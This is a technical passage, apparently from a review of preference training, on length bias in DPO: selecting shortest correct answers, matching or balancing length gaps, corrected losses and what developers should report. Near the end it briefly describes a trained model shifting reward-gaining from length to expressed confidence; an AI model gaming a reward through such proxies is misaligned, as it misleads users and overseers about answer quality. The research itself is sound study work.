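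In the example of eight rollouts, the pass rate is 5/8, correct answers average 800 tokens and the budget is 2,036 tokens. The correct answers of 420 and 1,450 tokens score 0.90 and 0.64. The incorrect ones of 700 and 1,900 tokens score −0.69 and −0.16. DAST makes up to two pairs per question, one from the correct answers and one from the incorrect ones. Here the shortest correct answer is chosen over the longest, and the longest incorrect answer is chosen over the shortest.

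The budget never causes a longer correct answer to be preferred over a shorter one. It affects pairs of correct answers mainly through a filter that drops the 15% to 18% of pairs with the smallest difference in reward. The difference here is 0.25, but it would have been 0.64 if all eight answers had been correct with the same average length. Easy questions are therefore more likely to contribute a pair that favours the shorter answer. The preference for longer answers comes entirely from pairs of incorrect answers, which made up 9% of the data for a 7-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 32-billion-parameter one. By coincidence, Sky-T1 used about the same share of pairs favouring the longer answer.

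For comparison, Shen and colleagues trained the same models on the shortest and longest correct answers alone, the rule Griggs and colleagues started with. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Before | Shortest correct over longest | DAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 accuracy | 94.4% | 89.0% | 95.8% |
| MATH500 tokens | 3,782 | 1,107 | 2,044 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 73.3% | 36.7% | 76.7% |
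| AIME 2024 tokens | 10,955 | 2,580 | 7,023 |
| GPQA accuracy | 65.2% | 63.1% | 65.2% |
| GPQA tokens | 6,410 | 2,455 | 5,535 |

The shortest-correct rule cut the number of AIME problems solved from 22 to 11 of 30, a drop too large to be explained by the small number of problems. The rule also shortened answers by almost the same proportion on the easiest MATH500 problems (72.0%) and the hardest (72.5%), while DAST shortened them by 58.5% on the easiest and 40.8% on the hardest.

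Removing one kind of pair at a time from the 7-billion-parameter model's data shows what each contributes on MATH500:

| Training pairs | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 4,039 |
| Correct pairs only, shorter chosen | 90.0% | 1,625 |
| Incorrect pairs only, longer chosen | 94.6% | 4,759 |
| Both | 93.6% | 3,309 |
| Both, plus correct over incorrect | 93.2% | 3,296 |

In Sky-T1, adding pairs of correct and incorrect answers made no difference, but adding pairs of two wrong answers, with the longer one chosen, restored the accuracy lost when answers became shorter. So in Sky-T1 too, the preference for length may have mattered more than the presence of wrong answers.

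Later tests were less favourable to DAST. Hong and colleagues ran the released 7-billion-parameter model on six mathematics tests, and it was slightly less accurate than the original model on all of them. Its answers were longer on three tests, shorter on the other three, and about 2% longer on average. (Their table gives 11%, which is the sum of the six changes, not their average.) *ChainPrune* reproduced the method and also found no consistent gain in accuracy. The comparison in the DAST paper is therefore stronger evidence against simply choosing the shortest correct answer than for DAST's own method.

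*Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* uses a question's difficulty to choose between direct answers and answers with reasoning. If all 16 of the model's direct answers to a question pass, the chosen response is a direct answer and the rejected response is one with reasoning, even if the reasoning also led to a correct query. Otherwise, the chosen response comes from the mode that passes more often, and the rejected response is an incorrect one from the other mode. If the modes tie, both responses come from the same mode. The method drops questions that neither mode ever solves.

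If a model answers a question correctly without reasoning in all 16 attempts, that is fairly strong evidence that the question doesn't need reasoning. A model with an 80% chance of being right on each attempt would get all 16 right only 3% of the time. DPO on 6,064 pairs built this way raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.2% on one benchmark and from 57.2% to 58.2% on another, and the trained model used reasoning more often on harder questions. It wrote 25% fewer tokens on the first benchmark and 18% fewer on the second than a model trained to reason every time. Most of that saving came from the supervised fine-tuning before DPO, and DPO cut tokens by about 6% and 4%.

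### Savings on wrong answers

Su and colleagues built preference pairs without a verifier or reference answers. They sampled two answers to each question in GSM8K and MATH and always preferred the shorter one. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models on these pairs with SimPO. Answer length fell by roughly 30% to 60%, and accuracy fluctuated but did not seriously decline.

Most of the reduction in length came from incorrect answers, which were much longer to begin with. Correct answers became only 10% to 25% shorter. As an example with invented figures, suppose a model gets 80% of questions right, with correct answers averaging 2,900 tokens and incorrect ones 6,500. If training shortens correct answers by 15% and incorrect ones by half, the average length falls by 28%, and about two thirds of that reduction comes from incorrect answers.

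Ending a hopeless attempt early saves computing time without reducing accuracy. But it doesn't mean that the model reasons more efficiently when it succeeds, so developers should report the length of correct answers separately. The method probably also works partly because longer attempts at the same question tend to be wrong more often. A label based only on length then agrees with correctness more often than it would by chance, at least for models that start out writing too much.

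### A cure or the same bias reversed

When both answers in a pair are correct, the shortest-correct rule labels them by length alone, as the longest-correct rule does, but with the bias reversed. Hong and colleagues' model became more concise even when it learned from wrong answers, and the model that Shen and colleagues trained on the shortest correct answers shortened its answers to hard problems as severely as its answers to easy ones. Neither result is what one would expect from a model that had learned to recognise unnecessary reasoning.

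The rule can still help, because the reasoning models in these experiments wrote far more than they needed to. The first large cut in length often reduced performance little or not at all. The results also depend heavily on how far the training goes. Shen and colleagues and Griggs and colleagues both trained 32-billion-parameter models for one pass over about 10,000 pairs, but Shen and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high, which may help explain why their shortest-correct model's performance fell so much more.

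Choosing the shortest correct answer also fails to account for how often short attempts succeed. Suppose that on a hard question short attempts pass 30% of the time and long ones 80%. If 8 of 16 rollouts are short, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them passes, so the rule will usually choose a short answer even though the model would do much better to write more. Sampling more rollouts raises that chance. Requiring every attempt to pass, as Hong and colleagues and the text-to-SQL rule do, largely avoids the problem, and Sky-T1's 1,000 added pairs counteract it by penalising short attempts that fail.

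The shortest-correct rule is therefore reasonable for a model that writes too much on questions it reliably solves, but risky as a default in other cases. A developer who uses it should watch accuracy on the hardest problems in particular, because accuracy on easier ones may fall much less. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, the model that lost half its AIME score lost only 5.4 points on MATH500.

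## Removing the length difference from the pairs or from the loss

Choosing the shortest correct answer replaces a bias toward long answers with a bias toward short ones. A developer who wants neither bias can change the pairs so that length no longer predicts which answer is chosen, or change the loss so that the extra length has less effect on training.

### Random choice and matched lengths

The simplest change is to choose at random among the correct rollouts. This removes the part of the length gap that the selection rule created, but leaves whatever gap the rollouts already had. For the earlier prompt with eight rollouts, random choice gives an average gap of −433 tokens because the failures are long. These are the gaps for all 15 possible pairs:

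| Correct response | Against 700 tokens | Against 1,100 tokens | Against 1,900 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 tokens | −280 | −680 | −1,480 |
| 510 tokens | −190 | −590 | −1,390 |
| 640 tokens | −60 | −460 | −1,260 |
| 980 tokens | +280 | −120 | −920 |
| 1,450 tokens | +750 | +350 | −450 |

Matching goes further by dropping every pair whose length gap exceeds a limit. A limit of about 10%, like the one in the factuality experiments near the start, keeps only one pair, the 640-token solution over the 700-token failure. A limit of 100 tokens keeps the same pair, and a limit of 300 keeps five. The 1,900-token failure is 450 tokens longer than the nearest correct solution, so any limit below 450 removes it. Matching therefore removes the runaway attempts first, and the model never trains against them.

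Matching also removes more pairs from some prompts than from others. In Hassid and colleagues' data, incorrect chains were much longer than correct ones on easy questions but about the same length on the hardest science questions, so a matched dataset will probably contain fewer easy questions than the original.

A 100-token limit on the length difference is looser than a 10% limit for short answers and stricter for long ones. In Natalia's case, the 100-token limit keeps the pair of B (70 tokens) and D (18), although B is almost four times as long, while the 10% limit keeps no pairs. For chains of thought that run to thousands of tokens, 10% allows a difference of more than 100 tokens.

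There is good evidence that matching works for a simple feature of style. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response before training. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one, it wrote 81.1. With the pairs reversed, it wrote 1.1. When both responses had three headings, the number barely changed, to 6.1.

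*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a full training recipe that limits the length difference in some preference pairs. For the general-purpose Instruct models, the developers took some pairs from a large and a small model and had GPT-4.1 judge others. The chosen responses tended to be longer than the rejected ones in both groups, with a gap of more than 500 tokens in a fifth of the pairs. The developers limited the gap to 100 tokens, but only for chat and multi-turn conversations, because they had found that longer outputs help on reasoning tasks. They chose this limit after trying several, reading responses and comparing scores with output length.

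DPO with the limit produced much shorter responses and lower scores on AIME and MATH than DPO without it, though it still raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 65.1% to 79.6%. After reinforcement learning, however, the model trained with the limit performed better, and its training had been more stable. The developers conjecture that a concise model makes better use of the 8,000-token cap on responses during reinforcement learning. If they are right, a lower score immediately after DPO is a poor reason to abandon a length limit when more training will follow.

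### Balancing the gaps

Matching limits the size of the gaps but doesn't balance their direction. In four of the five pairs within 300 tokens, the chosen response is the shorter one. A developer can instead keep large gaps and make them cancel, for example by putting +280 with −280, +350 with −450, and +750 with −680:

| Selection | Pairs | Chosen is longer | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15 | 3 | −433 |
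| Gap within 100 tokens | 1 | 0 | −60 |
| Gap within 300 tokens | 5 | 1 | −74 |
| Balanced | 6 | 3 | −5 |

The balanced set includes all three failures. In the toy model of stopping, the average length gap determines whether the first updates lengthen or shorten answers, so an average near zero leaves their length almost unchanged. Having equal numbers of positive and negative gaps doesn't guarantee an average near zero. For example, three pairs at +750 and three at −60 have an average gap of +345.

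Curci and colleagues point out that the balance also has to hold within each kind of prompt. Suppose that the mathematics pairs contain the shortcut from the earlier example, where a cutoff at 2,000 characters predicts the label 75% of the time, and that an equally large set of coding pairs contains the reverse. Over the whole dataset, the cutoff predicts the label no better than chance. But a model can easily tell mathematics from code, so it can still use the shortcut within each subject.

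The same thing can happen with difficulty. If the chosen responses are shorter on easy questions and longer on hard ones, a dataset whose lengths balance overall may still teach the model to adjust its length to the question. Some developers would want that, as Shen and colleagues did with their token budgets, so they should decide whether to keep the effect before removing it.

Another way to weaken the link is to put a length limit in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) started with 3,200 pairs and added 5,954 whose prompts included a limit. In 1,083 of the added pairs, the original winner broke the limit and became the rejected response, so the same text can win or lose depending on the instruction.

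Length is only one feature that can predict the label. In the simplified model in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), each feature of a response adds a fixed amount to its score, and DPO can reduce the loss through any feature that correlates with being chosen. Balancing these features one at a time could be slow. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) tried to cancel all style differences at once. They were teaching a model new facts, using reference answers as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference mainly in length and wording.

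A judging model identified these pairs, and the researchers reversed their labels. If a share $p$ of the pairs has a genuinely wrong rejected response, the reversed pairs get a weight of $p/(1-p)$. With two genuine pairs and three reversed ones, the weight is 2/3, and the style differences sum to 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. This cancellation assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair, and it is exact only at the start of training. The balanced version improved accuracy, while plain DPO on the same data didn't.

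A developer with verified rollouts could use pairs of correct solutions as counterweights in a similar way. Choosing the 1,450-token solution over the 420-token one gives a length gap of +1,030 tokens, enough to offset two or three random pairs from the same prompt. But it would also reward whatever else the longer solution contains, including false starts. Reversed pairs can also make the model less likely to end its responses. Yamamoto and Kawahara had to leave the end-of-response token out of the loss to keep the model from repeating itself endlessly.

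### Editing one trajectory

The length gap almost disappears if both responses are the same text with a few words changed. *EAVer* builds such pairs for its fact-checking agent, which splits a text into claims, searches for evidence and marks each claim as supported or unsupported. The rejected response is a whole rollout, including searches, evidence and notes, in which the agent found enough evidence but still gave a wrong verdict. The chosen response is a copy of that rollout with only the wrong labels corrected, both where the agent first gave its verdict and in the final answer.

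This produced 794 pairs, 405 correcting the label from supported to unsupported and 389 correcting it the other way. Without pairs in both directions, the agent could have lowered its rate of false support by marking everything as unsupported. The near-balance also offsets any small length gap caused by one label having more tokens than the other.

The loss covers only the label tokens. If $S$ is the set of positions that label tokens occupy, the log-probability in the DPO loss becomes

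$$\sum_{t \in S} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is safer than assuming the identical text cancels out. Tokens after the first changed label follow different text in the two responses, so identical tokens can still have different probabilities.

The method suits tasks in which the model gathers evidence and then makes a separate decision. It wouldn't work well for a chain of thought. Changing the 24 in rollout D to 72 would make the answer correct, but it wouldn't follow from the calculation above it, and training on it would teach the model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. For reasoning, the nearest equivalent is the branching pairs that Yuan and colleagues built, since each response continues from its own decision.

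### Four changes to the loss

Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward $r$ in the derivation of DPO, so the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the exact solution becomes $e^{(r-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ then gives the implicit reward plus $\alpha|y|$ plus the usual prompt term, which cancels as before.

The penalty now has a plus sign, because $r$ is the reward before the deduction. The labels reflect $r$, so the difference between the two rewards goes into the loss. With $m$ for the ordinary DPO margin, the result is

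$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

The length penalty has a plus sign so that it raises the margin $m$ when the chosen response is longer, which leaves the model less to learn from the pair. The weight on the update is $\sigma(-m-\alpha(|y_c|-|y_r|))$, which falls when the chosen response is longer than the rejected one and rises when it is shorter. With a minus sign, the model would learn most from pairs with long chosen responses.

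$\alpha$ has to suit the length of the responses. Park and colleagues used 0.01 for conversations in which responses averaged about 80 tokens. If the chosen response were 750 tokens longer than the rejected one, the same value would add 7.5 to the margin and cut the pair's starting weight from 0.5 to about 0.0006. On long chains of thought, most pairs with a longer chosen response would therefore contribute almost nothing to training.

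SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, is the equal-token loss mentioned earlier. It randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains, and adds up their log-ratios. On average, this sum equals the longer response's mean log-ratio per token times the shorter response's length. Lu and colleagues considered averaging over all the tokens instead, but preferred sampling because averaging smooths out the variation between tokens.

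LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, is the length-desensitised loss that Tian and colleagues tested. If $\ell$ is the shorter length and $\kappa$ a number between 0 and 1, each response's log-probability becomes

$$\sum_{t \le \ell} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \kappa \sum_{t > \ell} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At $\kappa = 1$, LD-DPO is plain DPO, and at $\kappa = 0$ the loss ignores every token past the shorter response's length. On general requests, LD-DPO produced responses 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's. In reasoning tasks, the discounted tokens usually include the longer solution's final answer. Tian and colleagues used $\kappa = 0.3$. At that setting, if a 1,450-token solution is paired with a 700-token one, its last 750 tokens have as much influence as 225 tokens at full weight.

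SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the lead the chosen response should have over the rejected one. In their tests, Liu and colleagues used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. Some developers average the log-ratios instead, which keeps the reference model. *Limite 1B* does this with $\beta = 5$, far above the usual 0.1, because averages are much smaller than sums.

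The table compares all of them on the earlier pair of 1,450 and 700 tokens. Log-probabilities again rise by 0.001 for each chosen token and fall by 0.001 for each rejected one. For SimPO, every token started at a log-probability of −0.3. The length-regularised loss uses $\alpha = 0.001$, and $\beta$ is 0.1 except in SimPO. The last two columns give the weight on the next update when the longer response is chosen and when it is rejected.

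| Loss | Value inside σ, longer chosen | Weight, longer chosen | Weight, longer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.215 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| Length-regularised | 0.965 | 0.276 | 0.631 |
| SamPO | 0.140 | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| LD-DPO, κ = 0.3 | 0.163 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| SimPO | −0.996 | 0.730 | 0.730 |

Only the length-regularised loss treats a pair differently when the chosen and rejected labels are swapped. The other three reduce the influence of the extra tokens, but the model can still learn that longer is better if most of the chosen responses in a dataset are longer than the rejected ones.

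The toy model of stopping makes this concrete. With log-ratios averaged over tokens, as in *Limite 1B*, stopping contributes the following to the margin:

$$\beta\left(\frac{1}{n_c} - \frac{1}{n_r}\right)\log\frac{h/(1-h)}{h_0/(1-h_0)}$$

When the chosen response is longer, the first bracket is negative, so the model still gains by stopping less often. For this pair with $\beta$ at 5, doubling the average length from 800 to 1,600 tokens adds about 0.0026, while the per-token changes in the example add 0.01. The corresponding figures under plain DPO are 0.047 and 0.215. Length adds about a quarter as much as content under averaging and about a fifth under the sum, so averaging hardly makes the shortcut less attractive. This may be why output length still doubled in Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment, where the loss also averaged over tokens.

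LD-DPO gives full weight to the shorter response's end token but discounts the longer one's, which is past the cutoff. If the longer response is chosen, the loss penalises stopping at 700 tokens more than it rewards stopping at 1,450. In the toy model with $\kappa$ at 0.3, doubling the average length adds 0.063 to the margin, more than it does under plain DPO. The effect may be weaker in a real model, whose end tokens depend on the preceding text, but it could partly explain why Tian and colleagues' outputs still grew by 19%. A developer could avoid it by giving both end tokens full weight.

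Averaging over each response also gives each token of a long response less weight than a token of a short one, so the loss penalizes long failures only weakly per token. To prevent this length bias in reinforcement learning, *Olmo 3* divides the loss by the number of tokens in the whole batch.

### How the corrected losses performed

In Park and colleagues' experiments, models trained with the length-regularised loss wrote only slightly longer responses than before DPO, and their win rates were about the same as plain DPO's. The fairest comparison is with plain DPO at a larger $\beta$, which also shortens responses by keeping the model closer to the reference model. At the same average length, the regularised models won nearly 20% more often on conversations and nearly 15% more often on summaries. Penalising length directly therefore seems better than raising $\beta$.

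The penalty matters more when a developer collects new pairs each round. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, using a reward model to label its responses. Without a penalty, responses on AlpacaEval 2 reached about 5,600 characters, and the length-controlled win rate was 45.5%. With $\alpha$ at 0.02 from the second round on, responses stayed near 2,000 characters, and the win rate was 50.5%. But the penalized model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. Either the penalty or the repeated training on general requests could have caused the drop, because the paper reports no GSM8K scores for the version without a penalty. It is therefore worth checking accuracy when using the method for reasoning.

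*BA-DPO* tested several corrections on MultiPref, the collection of human votes described earlier. The researchers measured output length and how accurately each model's implicit reward predicted votes not used in its training. They took the accuracy on pairs in which one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and subtracted the accuracy on the remaining pairs. A large positive difference suggests that the model relies on length.

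| Training | Tokens, 0.5 billion parameters | Difference | Tokens, 8 billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| Plain DPO | 385 | 12.6 points | 378 | 9.5 points |
| Length-regularised, α = 0.005 | 311 | −4.0 points | 317 | −3.8 points |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 points | 383 | 6.1 points |
| BA-DPO, one shared parameter | 341 | 1.9 points | 344 | 3.4 points |

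SamPO's outputs are clearly longer only for the smaller model. For the larger model, they are five tokens longer, which is within the noise. Its difference in accuracy fell somewhat, so SamPO seems to have made the implicit reward less dependent on length without shortening the answers.

The length-regularised loss gave a negative difference at both sizes, from which the researchers conclude that the model now favours the shorter response when lengths differ. This applies to how the model ranks given responses, since the ones it generated were still slightly longer than the reference model's. The form of the loss suggests why it overcorrects. If two responses have equal implicit rewards, the loss assigns the longer one a probability of $\sigma(\alpha \times \text{gap})$ of winning. With $\alpha$ at 0.005, that is 73% for a gap of 200 tokens and 88% for 400. In MultiPref, the much longer response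 won about 73% of the time, and some of those wins were presumably due to quality rather than length. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the probability is 98% for a gap of 200 tokens, and the smaller model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens.

BA-DPO learns the correction from the data. When one response is much longer than the other, it adds the same number to the longer one's score, however large the gap, and fits that number along with the model. With the fitted values, the longer of two otherwise equal responses would win 67% to 69% of the time. The correction removed about half of the length that plain DPO had added. The developer can't tell from the votes whether half is the right amount. The researchers prove that the same votes could arise if longer answers are better or if every voter merely likes them, so the developer has to decide how much length should count.

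With verified rollouts, the developer knows which answers are correct. If length still predicts the label, the correlation comes from the model's attempts rather than from anyone's preference for longer or shorter answers. Longer attempts may fail more often, and a correction that removes the correlation entirely could discard useful information.

### When brevity comes with the style

Matching lengths can also fail when the feature that the labels reward makes responses longer or shorter. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write short Chinese essays that sound less like AI. A judging model compared pairs of samples whose lengths differed by at most 100 characters, and it chose the shorter one in 68% of the pairs it judged consistently. The prompt asked for about 300 characters, but DPO on 240 pairs cut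 the model's median length from 237 to 75.

Balancing lengths over the whole dataset didn't help. Qian then trained on 90 pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 30 characters, and the median still fell to 121. (The paper's text gives 170, but its results table gives 121.) Qian attributes this to the judge's preference for colloquial writing, which also tends to be brief.

The matched pairs still favored brevity slightly, since the judge picked the shorter response in 62% of them, but a rough calculation suggests that this doesn't explain the result. If the gaps were spread evenly up to each limit, the average gap would be about −18 characters in the first dataset and −3.6 in the matched one. The push from length itself was therefore about a fifth as strong, and training was also shorter, yet the median fell 72% as much as with the first dataset, or 41% as much using the figure from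 the text. Something other than the length gap must have contributed, and style is the obvious candidate. The evidence comes from one very small model and few pairs, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

Adding a likelihood term like the one Pang and colleagues used, with a weight of 0.1, brought the median length back to 156 characters and kept most of the change in style. With a weight of 0.3, the median reached 173, but the style returned to roughly what it had been.

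Something similar probably happens in reasoning. Hassid and colleagues found that correct chains usually contain fewer changes of course than incorrect ones of about the same length. A model trained on matched pairs could learn to change course less often and so write less. A developer who saw the shorter outputs and added a correction for length would undo that improvement.

### Pressure on other features

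*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that removing one bias can strengthen another. Features such as length, confidence and formatting each give some indication of quality and tend to occur together. If a developer stops a model from gaining reward through one of them, the model can still gain it through the others.

The paper's main experiment used GRPO with a reward model that scored responses to general requests. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and subtracted a penalty from its reward for every 100 tokens in a response. Responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its score on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused both changes.

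It's less certain that the pressure moved from length to confidence. Hedges take up tokens, so a model may drop them just to save tokens. Either way, the answers became worse in a way that measuring length would miss. The length-regularised loss showed a similar pattern in *BA-DPO*. At the strength that collapsed answers to 138 tokens, 70% of them contained Markdown formatting, compared with 62% after plain DPO, though this model was very distorted.

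The paper also proves that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrected or moved the bias to another trait. The difference may appear only in the new responses that the trained model writes. The researchers surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported results to tell. They recommend measuring confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) alongside length and correctness, on responses from the trained model. For reasoning, a developer could also measure how many times the model changes course and what share of responses never reach an answer.

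### What to report

A developer can measure the length gaps in the pairs before training. The average gap alone is not very informative, because a few enormous gaps can hide a tendency for the chosen answers in the other pairs to be longer or shorter. The median and some percentiles are more useful, and *Olmo 3* gives the 80th percentile for both of its sources, 538 tokens for the judged pairs and 564 for the pairs from two models. Reporting these figures separately for each subject and range of pass rates also helps, since gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the total.

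Developers should report the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer, alongside the length gaps. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* does this well. The chosen response was longer in 1,894 of its original 3,200 pairs and shorter in 1,083, and the lengths differed by fewer than ten words in the other 223. Developers who have matched lengths should still report this share, because Qian's judge tended to choose the shorter response even when the lengths were within 30 characters of each other.

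After training, it is worth checking whether the model ranks the responses in a pair by length. For verified rollouts, this requires a set of pairs that the model has not trained on, but no new responses or judge. If the implicit reward favours the correct response in 90% of pairs where that response is longer but only 60% where it is shorter, the model is relying on length.

Accuracy at matched length shows whether longer outputs help, as Hu and colleagues' comparison of win rates did for general requests. For reasoning, researchers should report accuracy at several token limits, before and after training, and state how they treat responses that the limit cuts off. A single limit can favour a model that happens to finish just below it.

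Comparing lengths on easy prompts, the test described earlier, takes the least compute of these measures and may be the most informative. The developer should sample the starting and trained models at the same temperature and length cap, and compare the lengths of correct answers only.
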